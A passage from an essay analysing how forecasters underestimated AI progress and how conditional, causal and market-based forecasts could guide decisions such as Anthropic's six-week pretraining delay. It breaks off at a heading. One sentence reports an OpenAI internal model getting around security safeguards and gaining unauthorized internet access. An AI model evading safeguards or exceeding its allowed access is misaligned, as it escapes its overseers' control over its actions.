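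| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning that they show what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the panel had answered, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each and three different ones between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

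Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. That is a generous test, since a prediction can take three times as long as promised and still pass.

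The difference between superforecasters and experts matters less than the error they shared, and that difference may not last. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. A laboratory that had learned from the earlier results to trust experts over superforecasters would then have been choosing the forecast of slower progress.

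Even people known for expecting very fast progress underestimated revenue. The scenario *AI 2027* shows the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have unfolded 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Adding its writers to a pool of forecasters would therefore have raised the average forecast on most questions but could not have corrected the revenue forecast.

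### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future AI abilities. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, as *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the 17-million-line computer-readable proof, which independent mathematicians checked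 with several programs.

The 2054 date is a median, the year by which the group puts the chance at 50%, so the researchers may have given the event a small chance of happening by 2026. The date also depends on how the people running the survey processed the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that in earlier rounds each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment.

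Wording can also change the answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which two descriptions of AI taking over human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. It also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would tend to make the dates too early, so it can't explain why this one was far too late.

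Forecasters with good records did little better, even though they answered much later. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst. Some AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by then, but adding them to the pool would not have helped here because they made the same error.

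Official scores may hide this kind of error. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave a 2% chance for 2027 mainly because of this rule. His forecast will probably score very well, since no proof published in autumn 2026 can qualify before autumn 2028, but so will the same forecast from someone who thought AI was nowhere near solving such a problem. A laboratory choosing advisers by these scores couldn't tell which forecaster had understood the technology.

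### What forecasters got right

Forecasters underestimated what AI models would be able to do and how much money companies would make. But Todd notes that most of them correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 also had mixed results. The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

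| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
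| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath but overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It also overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who follow AI closely expect others to notice it as much as they do. Its median forecast for revenue was about half the actual figure.

Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so participants were fairly realistic about their uncertainty. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the answer.

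In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). So even though forecasters have underestimated AI progress, this comparison gives a laboratory no reason to favour people who expect that milestone in 2029 over people who expect it in 2035. It provides little evidence about committed sceptics, because 90% of the participants expected the milestone by 2040 and very few thought it was many decades away.

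### Why people missed in the same direction

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes, one of which was expecting progress to slow back toward its earlier pace. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the older and newer trends.

Suppose a measure of AI ability used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. After 18 months, it will have grown about 6-fold on the old trend and about 23-fold on the new one. A forecaster who assumes a number of doublings midway between the two trends will predict about 12-fold growth. If the fast trend continues, everyone who compromised this way will have predicted about half the actual growth. The compromise was still reasonable if the two trends seemed equally likely.

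The other mistake was misreading how benchmark scores rise. They often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the top. Suppose a model starts by solving 2% of a benchmark's problems and its odds of solving one double every three months. Its scores over the next two years will be about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%. A forecaster who extended the first rise, from 2% to 4%, in a straight line would expect only about 17% after two years.

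Knowing about the curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Some people in the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing quickly because the scores had reached the steep part of the curve, and their forecasts were too high.

A third possible cause is relying on base rates from a period when little changed. Mayland reasoned that the seven Millennium Prize problems had been open for an average of about 100 years and that people had solved one of them, which is one solution per 700 problem-years. With six left, the chance that humans or AI would solve another was about 0.9% a year, or 4% over five years.

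Forecasters did move well away from that figure. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave AI about a 20% chance of solving one by 2030 under the Clay rules, and Mayland gave 40%. Mayland had considered a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. OpenAI's model produced one about 20 months after that remark. Mayland had expected the rest of the panel to give the remark more weight, but it was hard to know whether to trust someone with a product to promote.

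The habit of expecting little change probably also helped forecasters to be right about economic growth and jobs. Predicting no change worked well in the XPT too, so giving up the habit on every question could make some forecasts worse.

### How much a run of misses proves

Alexander reports that some experts don't think these failures reveal a problem. They argue that good forecasters using a sound method can all miss in the same direction because the questions are linked. If AI progress speeds up, scores in mathematics and programming will rise together and companies will probably earn more. Epoch AI gives this some support, noting that scores on its five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all partly measure one general ability.

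The five outcomes in the first table and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem all exceeded most forecasts. If the forecasters had been right that each outcome was equally likely to turn out above or below their median, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all six being above it would have been 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

Now suppose instead that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, each outcome has a 90% chance of being above the median forecast, and if it is slow, a 10% chance. Each outcome is still equally likely to be above or below, so the forecasts are as good as before. But the chance that all six are above is now:

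½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 27%

Even a method so biased that every outcome was sure to exceed its forecast would make the six misses less than four times as likely as a sound method would. If the outcomes were independent, it would make them 64 times as likely.

In this example, any two outcomes have a correlation of 0.64. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, six such outcomes are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are worth fewer than 1.6. Listing dozens of AI benchmarks on which forecasters underestimated progress over the same period therefore provides little more evidence against their method than listing six.

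This defence works best for a single period. Forecasters who answer again a year later know that progress was fast and can adjust. If they adjust fully, their next forecast should be equally likely to be too high or too low. But Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. The XPT forecasts from 2022 and the LEAP forecasts from 2025 and spring 2026 alone give three underestimates, which sound forecasts would produce one time in eight. This is suspicious but not conclusive, especially since people count such misses after noticing a pattern.

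Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes another miss, by a forecaster who had ample opportunity to adjust. In mid-January, the writer predicted AI's abilities for 2026, and by early March the prediction for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low. Many forecasters probably adjust too slowly to evidence of rapid AI progress, though the number of misses makes this conclusion look much more certain than it is.

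### Averaging and correcting for past errors

The error identity held for these forecasts too, but when every forecast is below the outcome, every weighted average of them is also too low. Adding hundreds of experts doesn't correct this if they all expect the same trend to continue, even if they come from different professions. For a question about AI's abilities, one forecaster with a different way of extending trends would help a laboratory more than another hundred who share the panel's approach.

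The laboratory could also raise its advisers' forecasts to allow for past underestimates. How far depends on how much of the past error came from a lasting bias and how much from surprises that won't recur. Suppose both average zero before any data come in, follow normal curves and vary independently, with variance *B* for the bias and *S* for each period's surprise. If forecasts fell short by an average of *d* over *k* periods, the best correction is:

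*d* × *B*/(*B* + *S*/*k*)

Suppose outcomes have been twice as high as forecasts, a shortfall of one doubling, and *B* and *S* are equal. After one period, the laboratory should raise its next forecast by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. After three periods, the increase should be three-quarters of a doubling, a factor of 1.7. If the laboratory wrongly treated six linked questions from one period as six separate periods, it would use a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.4. Nobody knows the real ratio of *B* to *S* for AI forecasts, but the formula shows why the correction should be partial.

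Forecasters have already overcorrected once, after OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low among people who answered before o3 came out and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

A laboratory may also correct forecasts that its advisers have already corrected. In 2025, revenue was 1.9 times what the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey had expected. Todd's median forecast for frontier AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, which Todd thinks may turn out too high. Multiplying that forecast by 1.9 would raise it to $428 billion and probably make it much less accurate.

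Correcting the reasoning that produced the error is safer than raising all technology forecasts. XPT participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so raising those forecasts would have made them worse. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had stopped expecting a return to the older trend and had begun to read benchmark curves properly, and that his forecasts improved. An adviser can explain such changes, and others can check whether they apply to a new question.

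*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who forecast AI well did so largely by taking steady exponential trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Their record on politics, international relations and culture is worse, and Nardo thinks these areas will increasingly determine how AI turns out. A laboratory considering a delay can reasonably expect its rivals' models to improve faster than a typical panel predicts. It has no similar reason to think governments are more likely to step in, or rivals more likely to agree to slow down too, than the panel predicts.

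Forecasts of danger need the same care, because underestimating AI's abilities isn't the same as underestimating the harm it will do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a laboratory that raised its probability of rapid progress from 25% to 60% because of past underestimates should raise its risk estimate from 4% to 6.8%. Benchmark forecasts that were half the outcomes would not justify doubling the risk estimate to 8%.

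## Forecasting what an action would change

LEAP's median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A laboratory can't conclude from these forecasts alone that slowing progress would remove most of the risk, because the two forecasts describe worlds that may differ in other ways too. If progress is slow because researchers have run into technical obstacles, those obstacles may be what keeps the risk low, and a laboratory wouldn't recreate them by holding back its own model.

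### Event, conditional and causal forecasts

An event forecast gives the probability that something will happen, such as a catastrophe by 2100. A conditional forecast gives that probability if something else happens, such as the adoption of a treaty. A causal forecast gives the difference an action would make, all else equal. Decision-makers need causal forecasts, but tournaments have mostly scored event forecasts.

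Anyone can ask for a forecast of the risk with a treaty and another of the risk without it, but the difference between these conditional forecasts can mislead about the treaty's effect. In an invented example, a serious AI incident may or may not occur, and governments then decide whether to adopt a safety treaty.

| | After an incident | Without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 30% | 70% |
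| Chance that governments adopt the treaty | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the treaty | 20% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the treaty | 30% | 6% |

The treaty cuts the risk by a third in both situations. But governments are much more likely to adopt it after an incident, so 77% of the worlds with a treaty have had an incident, compared with 9% of the worlds without one. The correct conditional forecasts are:

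With a treaty: (0.24 × 20% + 0.07 × 4%)/0.31 = 16.4%

Without a treaty: (0.06 × 30% + 0.63 × 6%)/0.69 = 8.1%

The treaty seems to double the risk. To find its real effect, one has to use the same chance of an incident in both calculations:

With a treaty: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 4% = 8.8%

Without a treaty: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 6% = 13.2%

The incident is a confounder, something that influences both the action and the outcome. Statisticians write the 16.4% figure as P(catastrophe | treaty) and the 8.8% figure as P(catastrophe | do(treaty)), where "do" means someone imposes the treaty whatever the circumstances.

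Averaging can't correct the misleading comparison, because 16.4% and 8.1% are the right answers to the questions asked, and the mean of a larger group will tend to be closer to them. Suppose forecasters' estimates of the gap vary independently around the correct 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single forecaster has about a 20% chance of saying, by luck, that the risk is lower with the treaty. For the mean of 25 forecasters, the chance is about 1 in 60,000.

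A forecaster who gave the causal answer to the conditional question would score worse in a tournament. If governments adopt the treaty, the causal answer of 8.8% has an expected Brier score of 0.143, compared with 0.137 for a forecast of 16.4% (lower is better).

AI forecasters already give answers like these. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the US legislated a pause in training frontier models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Its forecast gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and its reasoning was that if one happened, it would almost certainly follow some great shock. The reasoning is sensible, but a policymaker who saw only the 62% and 8% might think the pause would cause disasters.

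### Evidence on conditional forecasts

Conditional questions also seem to be harder for AI models than ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had matched superforecasters on ordinary event questions, but in November experts who spoke to Alexander thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional ones. They expected gradual improvement, and a new benchmark should give a better measure in 2027.

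Another problem with conditional questions is that people can imagine different things when told to suppose the same event. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. It asked about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, measured by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. To qualify, effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

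The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Conditional on AI systems outperforming human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This result would therefore bring the groups much closer together, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their forecasts. Neither group would learn much from AI systems beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many participants already expected it.

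The groups still disagreed widely about what an acceleration would lead to. The survey asked about four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher figures when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that. Averaging their forecasts would therefore partly combine answers to different questions.

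METR treats the results as only suggestive because the survey had 18 participants. The survey also couldn't show whose conditional forecasts were accurate. Its conditions were mostly things people might observe about AI, so it couldn't show what any action would achieve.

Conditional forecasts are better suited to choosing what to watch. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, a method for finding the questions whose answers would be most informative about a later outcome. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presents ten questions on AI risk from this work, which involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters.

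In the treaty example, the estimated risk of catastrophe is 10.7% before any news. It rises to 16.4% on news that governments have adopted the treaty, and to 22% on news of an incident. Both are useful warning signs, even though the treaty reduces the danger. Telling causes from symptoms is necessary for choosing policies but not for choosing warning signs.

The same caution applies to the dashboard in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophe by a group of AI models. The models also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected, which the institute hopes will help people study the effects of policies. But AI may advance faster in worlds where companies are also more reckless, and a policy that slowed progress would not necessarily make them more careful.

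### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can use experiments to score causal forecasts. In a randomized trial, they assign people to a program by chance, so nothing systematically influences both who gets it and how they fare. The difference in the groups' outcomes then estimates the program's effect.

In Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the economist David Rhys Bernard describes a way to test long-range causal forecasts without a long wait. He chose seven trials already under way whose five- to ten-year results would soon be available. Participants saw only early results, typically from about two years in, so predicting a ten-year result was like making an eight-year forecast.

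This is apparently the study behind the earlier comparison of superforecasters and academics on development programs. Experienced forecasters and academics both predicted the effects better than members of the public. All three groups were overconfident, but the forecasters were the least so. Bernard recruited fewer forecasters than planned, but enough to find differences between the groups. Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger later wrote a preprint on the subject, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024).

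So some people can forecast an action's effects better than others, even years ahead. But these forecasters had seen each program's early effects, and a laboratory considering its first long delay has no early effects to look at.

Different methods of forecasting from early results can also all err in the same direction. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested a statistical technique that predicts a program's long-run effect from its short-run results, comparing its predictions with the long-run results of nine trials. Estimates from every version of the technique tended to be too low, so averaging them would not remove the bias.

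An effect measured in one setting may also not hold in another, a problem known as transportability. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) treats transportability and confounding as main issues in such forecasts. For instance, a trial that accurately measures a safety procedure's effect on today's models might still be a poor guide to its effect on models that can work unsupervised for weeks.

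Researchers can also use games to check causal forecasts, as IARPA's project did with Civilization 5. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is now doing this with Freeciv, a clone of Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see how often each result follows. If a decision raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, measuring that effect with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 5,000 games with the decision and 5,000 without it. The researchers can then check how much worse AI models do on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

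Alexander suggests that this loss of accuracy might be similar in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast overall. That seems optimistic, because a forecaster who knows Freeciv's rules knows roughly what can affect what, while people disagree about this for AI.

### The dispute over decision markets

In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed using betting markets to advise on decisions, an idea he called futarchy when applied to government. A company unsure whether to dismiss its chief executive would open two markets on its future share price, one conditional on the executive leaving and the other on the executive staying, and compare the two prices. Traders in the market whose condition wasn't met would get their money back.

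The objection is that these prices are conditional forecasts. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) gives the example of a play-money market on the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18% chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have thought that the zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But they may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would take other aggressive steps, and the prices don't show how much of the difference came from each belief.

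Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help, as Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin. The coin whose contract has the higher price gets flipped, and that contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Buyers of the other contract get their money back.

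Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, in which the side B always lands on was announced a day before the close. Before the announcement, traders priced B far above A.

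Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this as long as the organizers cancel bets below some price. The payouts then can't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, but the causal forecast does.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are biased but attributes the bias to the order of events. Traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone decides. In Bailey's experiment, the prices were right by the close, after the announcement. When the date of a decision is unknown, Hanson would hold a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

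Both sides agree that conditional and causal forecasts can differ. The forecasts match only if traders know everything that will influence the decision, and the two sides disagree about how easily a decision-maker can arrange this. Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that serious distortions are rare, and recommends letting people with inside information trade.

An AI laboratory would find it difficult to use a prediction market to forecast what a delay would change. The laboratory bases its decisions partly on private test results, so traders would take a delay as a sign that the tests had found something alarming. They would therefore raise their forecast of an accident given a delay, even if delaying made an accident less likely. If staff could trade, the price would reflect their knowledge, but it would also give rivals clues about the test results.

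One commenter on Dynomight's post defended the weaker claim that the market may still pick the best option even if its prices for unlikely options are wrong. Traders can cheaply bid up an unlikely option, such as a pause with a 1.5% chance of happening, because they will probably get refunds.

### Repairs for a decision made once

Random assignment is the most reliable fix. In Dynomight's version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get refunds and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker follows a coin flip. An incident can't influence a coin flip, so traders in the treaty example would forecast 8.8% and 13.2%.

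The refunds are essential. If governments made 5% of treaty decisions by coin flip but the bets stood in every case, the forecasts would still be 15.8% and 8.3%.

Hanson suggests a less demanding version, in which an organization randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise make. A reader asked whether the bets must also be conditional on the rejection being random, and the treaty example suggests they must. When governments want the treaty, the risk is 16.4% if they adopt it and 24.6% if it is randomly rejected, which correctly shows that the treaty reduces the risk by a third.

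Governments won't choose at random whether to adopt a treaty, and a laboratory can't commit its rivals to random choices. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes choosing at random only 0.1% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for.) Traders would then need much larger stakes to make their research worthwhile. One commenter suggested opening markets on 1,000 decisions and counting only one, chosen at random. But a laboratory deciding once whether to delay doesn't have 1,000 such decisions, so it would almost certainly refund everyone. It could still randomize smaller choices, such as which teams try a new safety procedure first.

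A natural experiment doesn't require anyone to randomize the decision. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, so that chance more or less picks the winner. Dynomight points out that a close result can have effects of its own, such as riots over who won. Similarly, a treaty that barely passed might be easier to ignore than one with wide support. The method also depends on a close vote, which nobody can arrange.

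Another solution, proposed by Alexander in *Mantic Monday* (2026), is to ask people today to predict what the conditional forecasts will be just before the decision. By then everyone would know whether there had been an incident. If there had, the forecasts would be 20% with the treaty and 30% without it. If there had not, they would be 4% and 6%. Weighting these by the chance of an incident gives 8.8% with the treaty and 13.2% without it.

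This could work for a laboratory that sets a date for its decision and shares its test results with the forecasters. It works less well for a treaty, which may have no fixed date until an incident puts it on the agenda.

Forecasters can also control for confounders by making a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances, as in the table for the treaty. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would require 1,024 forecasts, which would be absurd to ask of people but practical with AI models. According to Alexander, at least one company does something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The forecasters have to include every important confounder and leave out consequences of the action. For example, if the treaty prevented some incidents, treating the chance of an incident as fixed would hide part of the treaty's benefit.

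FutureSearch takes a simpler approach and tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, then forecast the outcome under each option. The company says this works when a specific person supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants usually meet these conditions. A laboratory's delay meets most of them, though the laboratory could end it early. A treaty meets fewer, because it involves many governments, takes years to negotiate and may allow withdrawal. FutureSearch judged the method by reading the forecaster's reasoning, without comparing its forecasts with known effects, and acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the problem in the legislated pause example.

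A laboratory can ask human advisers a similar question by having them estimate how likely an accident would be if a power failure forced it to wait six months. The advisers then have no reason to treat the delay as a sign of bad test results, as they might if asked only how likely an accident is if the laboratory delays. The error identity applies to their estimates of the delay's effect, so the laboratory still has a reason to average those estimates, even though it can never score them.

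## Actions that might do more harm than good

Some advisers may expect a delay to lower the risk of catastrophe, while others may expect it to raise the risk. A laboratory that can't tell which group is right faces sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an action does good or harm, as distinct from doubt about how large the effect is.

### Considerations that reverse a decision

Nick Bostrom calls an argument a "crucial consideration" if taking it into account would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. In one of his examples, a citizen plans to vote to help the better candidate win, decides not to after realizing that one vote almost never decides an election, and then decides to vote after all because a deciding vote could affect millions of people. Bostrom calls such a series of considerations a deliberation ladder, and people can't be sure that a further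 consideration wouldn't reverse their decision again.

Overlooking a crucial consideration can cost far more than misjudging a probability. Suppose a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if the laboratory kept its lead, but raise it by 2 points if a less careful rival took over. If *q* is the chance of losing the lead, the expected change in risk, in percentage points, is:

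2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

The delay lowers the expected risk if *q* is below one in three. The table shows two ways the laboratory could go wrong.

| Mistake | *q* the laboratory uses | *q* the evidence supports | Change it expects | Change it should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly misjudges the chance of losing the lead | 30% | 35% | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Never thinks about rivals | 0% | 60% | −1.00 | +0.80 |

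Both mistakes lead the laboratory to delay when it shouldn't. Misjudging the probability adds only 0.05 points to the risk, because a small error can reverse the decision only when the options are nearly equal. Overlooking rivals adds 0.8 points, and because the benefit of delay then looks so large, the laboratory may make things worse by delaying longer.

### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic recently faced a real decision of this kind. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, described what the company was doing about it.

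Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers someone would need to steal to run it). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if safety progress falls short by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety-related projects, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

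The direct argument for the delay is that a laboratory should have its safeguards ready before it builds a model that needs them. Amodei also hopes for an indirect benefit, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The delay would reduce risk well beyond Anthropic if rivals copied it. The evidence for a Race to the Top is mostly Amodei's own account. OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models, but that was in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

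Some critics think the six-week delay will achieve almost nothing. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate of only 2–3 days for how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

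The project expects more from waiting periods, in which a company doesn't use a new model for research on improving later models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Postpones full automation of AI research by | Postpones automation of nearly all white-collar work by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
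| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their figures are similar to Lifland's, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any error in it would affect both.

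An estimate of 2–3 days is far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. But the estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities. If better security stopped someone from stealing the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it didn't postpone those capabilities at all.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the public statement were false, someone inside would probably expose it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss, though other news may have moved the price.

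### Who gains if Anthropic waits

Other critics fear that slowing down will hand the lead to someone else. Leavy (2026) made this argument against Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he rejects a complete halt partly for that reason. He says US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic fell six weeks behind schedule, it would lose about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12–23% of its lead over China.

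Anthropic probably won't fall that far behind if its other research continues. If dangerous capabilities arrive only 2–3 days later because Anthropic is barely slowed, the company should lose only a few days of its lead. If they arrive almost on time because a rival builds them first, that rival has taken the lead. Critics who call the delay trivial and critics who say it helps rivals are therefore making different assumptions about what happens during the six weeks.

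How much a lost lead matters depends on whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, another of StanislavKrym's readers, suggests that things might have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if anyone else does. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of being first, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 70%. Now suppose a delay raises Anthropic's own figure to 85% but lowers its chance of being first by *x*. The overall chance becomes:

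0.85(0.5 − *x*) + 0.6(0.5 + *x*) = 0.725 − 0.25*x*

The delay is worthwhile if *x* is below 0.1, meaning that it lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by less than 10 percentage points. If Anthropic were no safer than its rivals, losing the lead would do no harm. Dearnaley's figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who disagree about Anthropic's safety record also disagree about whether it should slow down.

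There are further steps on this deliberation ladder.

| Consideration | Favours |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers get more time | Delaying |
| Rivals keep working and may overtake | Going ahead |
| A leading company makes the whole field go faster, so a smaller lead may slow it | Delaying |
| A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices | Going ahead |
| Stopping first may show China that the US is serious about a deal | Delaying |

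Amodei accepts that being ahead has both effects in the third and fourth rows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives more weight to the third because he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low to justify making others race. The last argument comes from Lifland, who wants a pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. A six-week delay in one company's pretraining is a much weaker signal than such a pause. A single consideration could outweigh all the others, even though three of the five rows favor delaying.

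### Bengio's call to leave

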